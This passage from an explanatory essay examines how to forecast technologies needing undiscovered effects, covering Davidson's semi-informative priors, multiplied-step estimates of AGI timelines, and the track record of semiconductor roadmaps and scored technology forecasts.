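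Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept. In an example he took from Popper, someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, which amounts to inventing it. MacIntyre did not count flying machines as radically new, since anyone who knew about birds and machines could combine the two ideas.

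MacIntyre's second argument misapplies a result from mathematics. Alonzo Church had shown that no general procedure can decide which statements of arithmetic have proofs. MacIntyre inferred that no program could identify even some of the conjectures that mathematicians will settle in the next ten years, but Church's result only rules out a method that is right about every statement. Forecasters need even less to estimate a probability, because they can use the rate at which past conjectures were solved without knowing anything about the proofs. AI Impacts, a research group, looked at how long notable conjectures had stayed open and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses this figure as evidence.

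A roadmap milestone usually describes what a machine will do and leaves open how it will do it. Popper and MacIntyre were right that nobody can describe the content of a discovery in advance, but a milestone can call for a thousand times more operations per joule without describing the discovery it depends on. Mises Wire, an economics website, gives the example of television, which people predicted before they knew how to make it. In 1908 the engineer Alan Campbell Swinton told readers of *Nature* that cathode rays could send moving pictures over a distance. He added that perhaps no known photoelectric effect was good enough for the camera, but that television would become possible if somebody discovered one that was. The BBC began regular broadcasts with electronic cameras in 1936.

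The philosophers' arguments count against a roadmap that sets a timetable for the stages of an unknown discovery or explains in detail what will follow from it. They don't rule out betting on whether a clearly described result will arrive. Popper himself accepted predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions.

Analysts cannot assign probabilities to AI catastrophes they haven't imagined, and they tend to imagine only the kinds of thing that have happened before. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem and proposes generating scenarios systematically to address it. Hardware forecasters have the same difficulty with technologies. If they add up the probabilities of only the approaches they can name, their total leaves out any that nobody has thought of yet.

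### Counting the years of failure

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. If you start by treating every possible daily chance as equally likely, the answer is (N + 1) / (N + 2), as though you had already seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without. For a technology that n years of effort have failed to produce, the same rule gives a 1 / (n + 2) chance of success next year.

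Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried the rule on artificial general intelligence (AGI), programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Laplace's rule implies that the participants should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so the rule's estimates start far too high. They also stay too high, with a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 even after 64 years of failure.

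Davidson replaced Laplace's one half with a first-trial probability, f, the chance of success in the first year of effort. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next one is

1 / (1/f + n/v)

The number v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how fast failure lowers the estimate. Suppose f is 1/100 and a century passes without success. With v at 1, the yearly chance falls to 1/200. With v at 10 it falls only to 1/110, and with v at 0.1 it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson thought the first of these the most reasonable reaction, and setting v to 1 also keeps the algebra simple. To get the chance over m more years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the product from one. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

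P = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

If a field has tried for 30 years and f is 1/300, the chance that it succeeds by a roadmap's ten-year deadline is 10 / (299 + 30 + 10), or about 3%. The table gives results for other values.

| First-trial probability | Years of effort for an even chance | Next 10 years, new field | Next 10 years, after 30 failed | Next 10 years, after 60 failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 91% | 24% | 14% |
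| 1/100 | 99 | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The answer depends mostly on f. In the lower rows, 60 years of failure hardly change it, because someone who expected to wait three centuries has no reason to be surprised yet. A long record of failure is strong evidence only against the expectation of quick success, though people often cite it as conclusive, most commonly in the case of fusion.

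The choice of start date makes little difference to the estimate for a milestone easier than the one Vaire believes in, a single commercially successful reversible processor within 15 years. Counting from Bennett's work in 1973 gives 53 years without success, and counting from JASON's recommendation in 1984 gives 42. With f at 1/100, the chance of success is 9.0% using the 1973 start and 9.6% using the 1984 start. Lowering f to 1/300 cuts both to about 4%.

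### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson took f from reference classes, sets of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability. He most trusted the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of success in a century, or f = 1/300. A more optimistic reading gave 1/50.

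Two other reference classes gave upper bounds on f. Davidson assumed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build about ten transformative technologies and that the expected number to arrive in a decade was below 0.5, which puts f below 1/100. He also assumed that history contained two developments that changed work and society as much as AGI might, which puts f below 1/130. The mathematical conjectures, which gave 1/170 a year, had the best data of the four classes but were the least like AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

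Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide, describes the choice of reference classes as one of the method's most important parts. But it mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for f as 4%, which was the chance of AGI by 2036 that he derived from f = 1/300. Using f = 4% in the 30-year example would give 16% instead of 3%.

The ceiling on the number of arrivals is the most useful part for judging hardware. Someone who gives each of twenty unproven chip technologies a 15% chance per decade expects three to arrive, and can compare that with how many arrived in past decades. Picking the right class for a particular company is harder. Unconventional AI is trying to replace the way digital chips compute, and it is also a well-funded startup with an experienced founder. Classifying it by one description or the other gives quite different values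 of f, and no formula determines which class to use. Scoring forecasts could eventually show which ways of choosing a class are most accurate, but forecasts about a discovery that may take 30 years also take a long time to score.

### What counts as a trial

Research doesn't come in separate attempts, so any definition of a "first trial" is artificial. Under Laplace's rule, the choice of definition changes the forecast substantially. Treating each year as a trial gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first decade, while using months gives 99% and using two-year blocks gives 83%.

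Davidson's solution is to fix the chance of success over a whole period and calculate f from it. Suppose a forecaster would have given a new field a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years. Then f is 1/181 for yearly trials or 1/2,161 for monthly ones. After 30 years of failure, both give a 4.5% chance of success in the next ten years, so the choice of trial length doesn't affect the forecast. The forecaster still has to justify the 10%.

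A trial can also be a unit of effort. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in a field's total researcher-years as one trial, and did the same for the computing power used for the largest AI system. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power, because he expected both to grow quickly. Doubling a field's total researcher-years adds about 70 trials and quadrupling them adds about 139, so quadrupling gives nearly twice the chance of success that doubling does, as long as that chance is small. The $475 million invested in Unconventional AI should raise an estimate in this way, but only if the extra researchers find things the existing ones would have missed.

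The formula also treats success as a single event, though success may require several achievements. Davidson tested versions in which a field had to complete several steps in order. In these versions, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades, it is within a factor of two of the chance given by the simple formula, because he left open how many steps remained, including the possibility of only one.

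That reply works less well for a milestone with no mechanism, because forecasters know that somebody still has to find the effect, design a device around it and get a factory to make it. If everything after the discovery takes five years, a target ten years away leaves only five for the discovery. With f at 1/100 and after 30 years without success, the chance of meeting the target drops from 7.2% to 3.7%. A five-year target like Unconventional AI's would leave no time for the discovery, unless the company already has the effect it needs.

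Davidson's final version mixes several of these rules, giving less weight to those that had expected AGI sooner. It also assigns some probability to AGI being impossible, initially 10% in his central case. For hardware, estimates of physical limits can supply the probability that a gain is impossible. Ho and colleagues' estimate left a 14% to 25% chance that ordinary chips have room for another 1,000-fold gain. A forecaster who would give that gain a 7% chance in ten years if the room exists should therefore lower the overall estimate to between 1% and 2%.

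The mixture gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave between 1% and 18%. He deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI was to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high. AI systems have improved so much since then that the omission probably now makes them too low.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

The opposite method is to break a milestone into steps and estimate the probability of each. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for an Open Philanthropy contest, uses this method to estimate how likely AI is to do nearly all valuable human work by 2043 for less than $25 an hour. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, had done well in several forecasting tournaments, and had studied possible successors to the silicon transistor, including reversible computing, for his doctorate.

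| Condition, assuming the earlier ones hold | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
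| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

AI has changed a great deal since 2023, and the estimate is now interesting mainly for its method. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The ten would have to average about 80% for their product to exceed 10%.

Some of the numbers are open to challenge. The 16%, for example, rests partly on a guess that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and even the low end of that range is a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's. But raising the 16% to 60% would lift the total only to 1.5%, so the low result doesn't depend on this one input.

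Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name two more general weaknesses of chains like this. A chain may leave out other routes to the goal, and the forecaster may estimate each step on its own instead of assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover most routes, and that they did adjust for earlier success. For instance, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does and would face a higher risk of war. As the war example shows, success at one step can make a later step harder.

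More often, though, the steps in a roadmap tend to be hard together or easy together, which can greatly change their joint chance of success. Five independent steps with a 60% chance each have a joint chance of 0.6^5, or about 8%. Suppose instead that the field is equally likely to be healthy or stuck, and that each step has a 90% chance in a healthy field and a 30% chance in a stuck one. Each step considered alone still has a 60% chance, but the joint chance is now about 30%, almost four times as high. The first success is evidence that the field is healthy, so it raises the chance of the second to 75%, and after four successes the chance of the fifth is 89%. A forecaster who uses 60% for every step underestimates the joint chance because each later step matters only if the earlier ones have succeeded.

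Having more routes raises the chance of success. If six independent approaches each have a 15% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85^6, or 62%. Optimists favour this calculation, but it holds only if the approaches really are independent. Oscillators, reversible logic and thermodynamic chips rely on different physics, but all of them have to exchange data with memory, run useful software and be manufactured at an acceptable price. Suppose a shared obstacle of this sort might block every route. In each row below, any single route still has a 15% chance overall.

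| Chance that a shared obstacle blocks all six | Chance for each route if it doesn't | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 62% |
| 50% | 30% | 44% |
| 80% | 75% | 20% |

Evidence that the routes have different problems is therefore very useful. For example, DARPA, the US defence research agency, has judged that rival approaches to quantum computing face different obstacles.

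A forecaster can combine the two calculations by separating the steps that all routes share from the rest. Suppose there are six routes, each with five steps that have a 60% chance of success. If the routes share no steps, the chance that at least one succeeds is 38%. If they share two steps, say software and manufacturing, the chance is 0.36 × (1 − 0.784^6), or 28%. The forecaster can add a seventh route to represent one nobody has thought of, using Davidson's formula to estimate its chance. The 60% is only illustrative, and any such figure for an effect that nobody has observed is largely a guess.

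### When the evidence cannot settle the number

Careful forecasters with much the same evidence have reached very different estimates. Davidson's 8% by 2036 is 20 times Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% by 2043, even though the lower estimate covers seven more years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a stricter definition, which also required AI at scale and robots, but the contest's judges used a similar one and put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

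*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines a canonical probability as one on which all reasonable scientific frameworks converge, given the available evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid striking the Earth is canonical even though nobody has seen it happen, because everyone accepts the same orbital mechanics and each new observation narrows the estimate. In a reply to a critic, the essay's author distinguishes events that are only unprecedented, such as the asteroid strike, from those with an "unidentified generative mechanism". AI catastrophe is in the second group because people disagree about the process that would produce it, and a roadmap milestone with no known mechanism is in the same position.

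Bayes' rule updates the odds on a claim by multiplying the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. For example, Un-0's images shouldn't change the odds between believers in oscillator chips and sceptics who doubt only the energy saving, because both would have expected them.

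The same evidence can also move two people's views further apart. In an example from the essay, an AI model finds many unknown security flaws. One observer concludes that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, and another that the scare will lead to regulation in time. Vaire's first chip could divide hardware forecasters in the same way. One might see its 30% energy saving as a first step toward larger savings, while another might see it as one more round of DeBenedictis's infinite loop.

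The critic objected that the everyday world contains plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, enough for an ideal reasoner to settle the dispute. The author answered that the amount of evidence doesn't help unless the evidence discriminates between the views. That is logically correct, but the essay's claim that even a thousand years of data might not help is much less convincing for chips than for the end of the world, because somebody can build an oscillator chip and measure its energy use. The essay's other main argument, that no program can reliably recognise a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", doesn't apply to operations per joule.

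A disputed probability can also be good enough to act on. After 30 failed years, Davidson's range for f gives a 1% to 7% chance of discovery within ten years. The utility that should ignore better chips until their chance passes 50% can ignore them anywhere in that range, and even at Laplace's 24%. The investor who should act above 1% is at the threshold at the low end of the range and above it elsewhere. For an investor whose threshold is 4%, which falls inside the range, the decision depends on the choice of reference class.

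The essay suggests that rival camps agree beforehand on an observable precursor and on what it would mean. Suppose a believer gives an oscillator chip a 50% chance of eventually reaching its target and a sceptic gives it 5%. They agree on an energy measurement that the chip has an 80% chance of passing if the approach can reach the target and a 10% chance if it can't. A pass multiplies both people's odds by eight, which takes the believer to 89% and the sceptic to 30%. A second, independent pass takes them to 98% and 77%. If the chip fails the first test, the believer drops to 18% and the sceptic to about 1%.

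## What happened to past roadmaps and forecasts

Davidson's estimates vary so much because nobody knows for certain which past cases resemble a new technology. The semiconductor industry provides an unusually useful set of cases. For more than two decades, its engineers published tables of what chips would have to do over the next 15 years and marked in colour the numbers that nobody knew how to reach. Many of those years have passed, so anyone can compare the tables with the chips that were built.

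The US Semiconductor Industry Association sponsored its first semiconductor roadmap in 1992. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998 to form the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which ran until 2015. Working groups with 839 experts contributed to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001). All of its dates have passed, so we can check them.

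### White, yellow and red cells

Each row of an ITRS table gives a property of a chip, such as the size of a memory cell, and each column gives a year. A white cell means manufacturers have a solution and are optimising it, a yellow cell means they know of one, and a red cell means nobody knows of one that a factory could use. Engineers called the point where a row turned red the "red brick wall".

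The industry expected its roadmap to include some red areas, where no solution was known yet. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* explains that the roadmap's 15 years covered five generations of chips. Companies would pay for work on the first two themselves, while universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead on the fifth, for which many solutions did not exist yet. By 2001, however, most of the red areas were within five years. The 1999 edition had put the wall at 2005, and the 2001 edition moved it up to 2003 because companies were shrinking their chips faster than planned.

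The 2001 edition expressed concern that readers were ignoring the colours. It said that treating every number as on its way to certain implementation "would be a serious mistake", and it described two kinds of red. For some values, the experts agreed that the industry would eventually reach them, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any proposed solution. For others, they agreed that the industry would never reach them, because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would stop. The tables used the same red for both kinds, so a reader could not tell them apart.

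The numbers in one row that Kyu reproduces look like the second kind. Computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the row gives the thickness of the capacitor's insulating layer, expressed as an equivalent thickness of silicon dioxide. It falls from 2.04 nanometres in 2001 to 0.010 in 2016, about a twentieth of the width of a silicon atom. To reach the 2016 figure, a real film 5 nanometres thick would need a material 500 times better than silicon dioxide at holding charge between its faces. Manufacturers never found one, so they made the capacitors taller, which gave them more area.

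A central committee also set deliberately ambitious headline figures, partly as a "top-down business incentive" to offset the working groups' tendency to be cautious about their own fields. In 1994 many experts doubted that Moore's law could hold for another 15 years, but Spencer and Seidel recall in *International Technology Roadmaps* that nobody could agree on how it would slow down, so the coordinating committee based other figures on the assumption that it would continue.

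### A barrier that fell

The best-known success concerns the insulation under a transistor's gate, the electrode whose voltage opens and closes the switch. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon channel below. To control the channel well, the gate needs enough capacitance:

C = κε₀A / t

A is the area of the gate, t is the thickness of the insulation, ε₀ is a constant of nature and κ, the dielectric constant, depends on the material. As engineers shrank the area, they made the insulation thinner to compensate. By 2001 it was less than 2 nanometres thick, and electrons were leaking through it by quantum tunnelling.

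By the formula, a material with a larger κ can be thicker and still provide the same capacitance, and the extra thickness reduces tunnelling very steeply. Silicon dioxide has a κ of 3.9 and hafnium oxide around 20, so a hafnium oxide layer can be about five times as thick. The ITRS said in 2001 that chips might need such a material by around 2005, and that the silicon gate electrode would also have to be replaced.

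Intel shipped processors with hafnium-based insulation and metal gates in 2007. The roadmap's compilers had correctly predicted both changes but expected them about two years too early. They had also expected low-power chips for portable devices to need the new material first, but Intel put it into desktop and server processors. Research on the problem had begun in the mid-1990s, so finding a solution took more than a decade of trying materials whose behaviour in a working transistor was hard to predict.

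This case is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about undiscovered physics because chemists already knew of materials with a high κ. Nobody knew how to put one into a transistor without ruining it, so the problem belonged to the third grade of ignorance, an effect without a manufacturable design. Red cells cover both that grade and deeper kinds of ignorance, so a good record on them is weaker support for a milestone like Unconventional AI's, whose central effect nobody has measured.

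### The record on size

The early roadmaps were too pessimistic about how fast chip features would shrink. The table compares the 1994 roadmap's dates, as Spencer and Seidel give them, with the dates Kyu gives for the actual processes.

| Smallest feature | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 micrometres | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | July 2001 |
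| 0.10 | 2007 | May 2004 (sold as 90 nanometres) |
| 0.07 | 2010 | January 2006 (sold as 65 nanometres) |

The last rows overstate the industry's progress because the names of chip processes gradually became marketing labels. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* notes that the names stopped matching real dimensions years ago. Still, a company that relied on the 1994 dates would have been behind its competitors by 2001.

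Chipmakers also overcame later barriers. In 2005 every requirement for transistors beyond the 45-nanometre generation was red, according to Kyu, but manufacturers introduced 32-nanometre chips in 2010, 22-nanometre chips in 2012 and 14-nanometre chips in 2015. Kyu finds that a breakthrough typically took 12 to 15 years from the start of research to mass production. That figure comes only from breakthroughs that happened, so it has the same bias as Davidson's list of successful technologies and is best read as the time a success takes. By that measure, a five-year target is plausible only if somebody began the essential research seven to ten years ago.

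Solving a technical problem could also make the forecasts worse. Kyu traces the size of a DRAM cell through eight editions. In the 2001 edition, the red brick wall for cell size was 12 years away. By 2007 a radical change in the transistor's structure had provided a solution, so the compilers sped up their targets. The table shows what each edition expected for 2017.

| Edition | DRAM cell size expected for 2017 (square micrometres) |
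|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.0025 |
| 2005 | 0.0024 |
| 2007 | 0.0024 |
| 2009 | 0.0013 |
| 2011 | 0.0013 |
| 2013 | 0.0016 |
| 2017 (that year's own figure) | 0.00265 |

The forecasts from 2003 to 2007 were within 10% of the 2017 figure. Those from 2009 and 2011 were too small by half, although the compilers had more information and a shorter period to forecast. The compilers seem to have mistaken one breakthrough for a faster trend. The same mistake could easily occur in an AI roadmap written after a good first chip.

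### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. The 2001 ITRS projected the fastest on-chip clock speeds for years up to 2016. The table compares those projections with the standard speeds of fast Intel desktop processors.

| Year | 2001 projection | Intel desktop processor | Projection divided by actual |
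|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 2.0 GHz (Pentium 4) | 0.8 |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz (Pentium 4) | 1.1 |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 3.0 GHz (Core 2) | 2.2 |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.3 GHz (Core i7) | 3.5 |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 3.5 GHz (Core i7) | 5.5 |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4.0 GHz (Core i7) | 7.2 |

Some specialised processors ran faster, such as IBM's POWER6 at 4.7 GHz in 2007, but none came near the later projections. The roadmap did very well for three years, so anyone who checked it in 2004 would have had good reason to trust it.

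The problem was heat. A switching circuit uses power in proportion to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out that if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of k and reduce the voltage by the same factor, capacitance falls by k and frequency can rise by k, so each transistor's power use falls by a factor of k². The same area then holds k² times as many transistors but uses the same total power, so chips could become denser and faster without running hotter.

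If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat from each square millimetre rises by a factor of k². A typical generation shrank dimensions by a factor of 1.4, so that heat would double each time.

The voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns off when its gate voltage drops below a threshold, but a little current still gets through. At room temperature, the gate voltage must drop at least another 60 millivolts to cut that current tenfold. This minimum comes from the thermal energy of electrons, so better manufacturing cannot lower it in an ordinary transistor. Even in a transistor that reaches the minimum, lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt raises the leakage about 46 times. The 2001 edition projected that fast chips would run at 0.4 volts by 2016. Desktop chips still needed more than 1 volt at full speed, so each switching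 event used at least six times as much energy as it would at 0.4 volts.

The industry's experts knew about this. Dennard's 1974 paper pointed out that leakage would not scale like everything else. In 1995 he, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi published guidelines up to 2004 and expected leakage to remain manageable until then. Their forecast was accurate, since Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004. Yet the 2005 edition of the ITRS projected that clock speeds would grow by about 17% a year until 2022.

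The 2007 edition cut the forecast growth rate from 17.2% to 8% a year. Over ten years, the old rate gives a 4.9-fold increase and the new one a 2.2-fold increase. The compilers also added maximum power for the first time to their list of reasons why the old trend in clock speeds could not continue. Earlier lists had mentioned heat, but only as an argument against splitting a processor's work into ever shorter steps. Even the 8% rate was too high, as the Intel processors in the table improved by about 3% a year between 2007 and 2016.

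*The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* describes how chipmakers worked around stalled clock speeds by using the extra transistors to put two or more processing cores on a chip, which could share many tasks while using less power in total. Total computing power therefore kept rising long after the stall. A forecaster in 2001 who treated a stall in clock speeds as the end of progress would have been wrong about total computing power, but one who counted on fast processing of a single sequence of steps would have been disappointed.

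Several other expectations from 2001 are also easy to check.

| Expected in the 2001 edition | What happened |
|---|---|
| New gate insulation by about 2005 | Arrived in 2007 |
| FinFETs or other new transistor shapes by about 2007 | Intel introduced FinFETs in 2012 |
| DRAM cell of 0.0041 square micrometres in 2013 | 0.0047 in 2013 |
| Silicon wafers 450 mm across by 2013 | Never adopted; 300 mm is still standard |
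| Supply voltage of 0.4 volts in 2016 | Not reached |
| Clock speed of 28.8 GHz in 2016 | About 4 GHz |

These six cases are too few, and too well known, to give a success rate. But the new material and the new transistor shape did arrive, though late, while the two worst misses were performance figures that needed many properties of a chip to improve together. A thousandfold gain in a machine's energy efficiency is that kind of figure. The larger wafers failed because they would have required a new generation of expensive equipment, and the industry decided that the savings did not justify it.

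### Were the numbers only targets?

The ITRS presented its clock-speed figures as both targets and forecasts. It calls its numbers "targets", meaning what the industry needed in order to stay on Moore's law, and such a need can be real even if nobody meets it. But a note to the same tables describes the numbers as "current best estimates" of when each technology would be introduced. A reader had little chance of knowing whether a particular number was a target or a forecast.

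Sebastian Nickel, who studied how well the industry had foreseen the end of rising clock speeds, asked several insiders whether the changes in the 2007 edition showed that earlier editions had failed to predict the problem, or only that the industry had kept ambitious targets until it had to give them up. Most of the replies were about the engineering. Dennard said that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", that prediction is difficult, and that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." He thought Texas Instruments had quit far too early.

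"Moore's law" covered several different predictions, which stopped holding at different times. Dennard was right about transistor size, and those who doubted him were repeatedly wrong. But someone who predicted in 2004 that clock speeds would stop rising would have been clearly right. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) shows that the cost of a transistor followed Moore's law fairly well from 2004 to about 2012, then levelled off. Reducing cost was the industry's main purpose, and the 2001 roadmap assumed a reduction of 29% a year.

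Whether to rely on a roadmap target depended on what a company stood to gain or lose as well as the odds, so the same target could be useful to one company and dangerous to another. A chipmaker that gave up on smaller transistors could lose its market, so it was sensible to fund research even if success was unlikely. A software company that designed a product to run only on a 10 GHz processor had no comparable reason to take the risk.

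### What the industry still has to solve

The ITRS ended in 2015. In 2016 IEEE, an engineers' professional body, started its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which also looks 15 years ahead. IEEE's *What is the IRDS™?* calls the roadmap "a set of predictions", which makes it harder to defend its numbers as only targets. The IRDS has also started to treat heat and speed together, and IEEE's *More Moore* (2020) charts power alongside clock frequency.

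Many of the open problems concern lithography, the use of light to print patterns on silicon. The finest pattern that one exposure can print has a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of

0.25 × wavelength / NA

Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The most advanced machines in general use work with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have an NA of 0.33, so their limit is 10.2 nanometres. Chen (2025) points out in *Rethinking Multipatterning for 2nm Node* that the 2022 edition of the IRDS called for 10 nanometres in 2025, just beyond that limit.

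Manufacturers can get around the resolution limit by printing a pattern in several passes, or lower it to 6.1 nanometres by using new machines with an NA of 0.55. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* reports that the first commercial machine of this type passed its acceptance tests in December 2025. The lithography chapter of IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update* (2023) lists what such machines still need, including better light sources, masks and materials, and better control of random defects. It treats a further move to "hyper-NA" optics as uncertain. Most of this work is difficult engineering based on demonstrated effects.

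IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) covers devices that might replace today's transistors in a separate chapter, Beyond CMOS. According to the roadmap's summary, the chapter assesses these devices' long-range potential and maturity, and identifies the scientific and technological challenges they must overcome before the industry will accept the risk of developing them. The separation is sensible because it makes readers less likely to confuse a device that physicists are still studying with the next step in an established process.

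The industry now expects ordinary shrinking to stop, though the expected date keeps changing. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that a 2017 IRDS white paper forecast that the shrinking that made chips cheaper would continue only until about 2024. The 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre, shows the spacing between transistor gates shrinking until 2030 and then staying at 42 nanometres. Tom's Hardware notes that later gains in density would have to come from other changes, such as stacking transistors.

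AI has brought back very large targets. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Grand Challenge RD Priorities for U.S. Government Semiconductor Investments* (2025) discusses a 100-fold to 1,000-fold improvement in the rate at which chips run trained AI models. It states that this "necessitates breakthroughs" in memory, in the connections between chips and in removing heat. The association sponsored the predecessors of the first coloured roadmap, and this wording is equivalent to a red cell. Unconventional AI wants to replace the digital logic itself, whereas the association thinks slow memory and connections are wasting the potential of existing logic.

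### Forecasts that people have scored

The chip industry had money, a steady trend and thousands of engineers working towards the same dates, so its record may be better than most. Studies of forecasts in other fields give very different success rates.

Kott and Perconti (2018) published one of the most favourable assessments of past forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in about 2020. The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, a US Army project and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the predictions in their own fields from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. When the ratings differed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable experts. The final ratings averaged 0.76.

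They compared this with earlier studies, whose results range from 0.14 to 0.80.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military technology | 20–30 | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 |
| Mental health care, made in 1981 | 30 | The event happened, or didn't, as predicted | 0.72 |
| Computers and communications, made in 1967 | 33 | Judged to have come true by 2000 | about 0.80 |
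| Other fields, made in 1967 | 33 | The same | below 0.50 |
| Technology forecasts studied by Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Happened close to the predicted year | 0.14 |

The scoring rules explain much of the gap between 0.14 and 0.76. Fye and colleagues (2013) required an event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke guessed that his satellites were half a century away, which would have given him a window of 15 years on either side of 1995. The first one was launched in 1964, so his forecast would have counted as wrong because it was too pessimistic. It would have passed under Kott and Perconti's rule, which accepted anything that arrived by the predicted year.

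Their rule is lenient in other ways. A system needed to reach only level 8 on the readiness scale, meaning that somebody had built it and qualified it by testing. It also counted if a company offered it for sale, or if any country used it experimentally. One forecast, made in 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force had already had one for about six years. Predictions like this raise the average without showing foresight. By a still looser measure, 89% of forecasts were correct because they pointed to an active and advancing field of research, as a forecast of commercial fusion power by 2020 would have done.

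The studies also covered different kinds of forecasts. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts that looked more than 20 years ahead, so the time horizons behind their 0.14 barely overlap with those that Kott and Perconti studied. The mental health study had only 18 predictions, and half of them were that something would not happen. Thirteen were right, but someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

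The difference between fields is more useful than any of the averages. Kott and Perconti found an average of 0.87 for technologies that collect and process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Weapons that fire directly at a visible target scored lowest, at 0.50. That category included lasers and electromagnetic guns, and some of its forecasts were bound to fail because one forecaster predicted that such weapons would not be available and others predicted that they would. The 1967 forecasts showed a similar pattern. Richard Albright, who scored them, suggested that accurate forecasts were possible because computers were already clearly getting cheaper and more powerful in 1967.

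That is a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't fully account for clock speed, which also had a long, steady trend. A new kind of AI chip processes information, but the difficulty is in making the physical device, so the score for physical technologies is probably the better comparison. Even that score may be too high, because lasers and electromagnetic guns relied on effects that engineers could already demonstrate.

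None of these studies separates forecasts that had a known mechanism from those that did not. Kott and Perconti removed some of the evidence for this distinction when they changed statements that a technology might be available if a certain line of research succeeded into statements that it would be available. This made the forecasts easier to score but mixed predictions that needed a discovery with predictions that needed only development. They also did not count technologies that arrived but that nobody had predicted, an omission they considered serious.

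The old chip roadmaps could fill part of this gap. They contain thousands of numbers that were colour-coded before anyone knew the outcome, and new editions followed every two years. A researcher could take every red cell from 2001 and record whether manufacturers reached the value, how late, and whether a workaround made it unnecessary. Comparing the results with those for white and yellow cells would show how much a missing solution lowers the chance of success. Kyu did something like this for a single row. A full count would give forecasters a far better starting probability than a list of famous inventions.

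### Betting on LK-99

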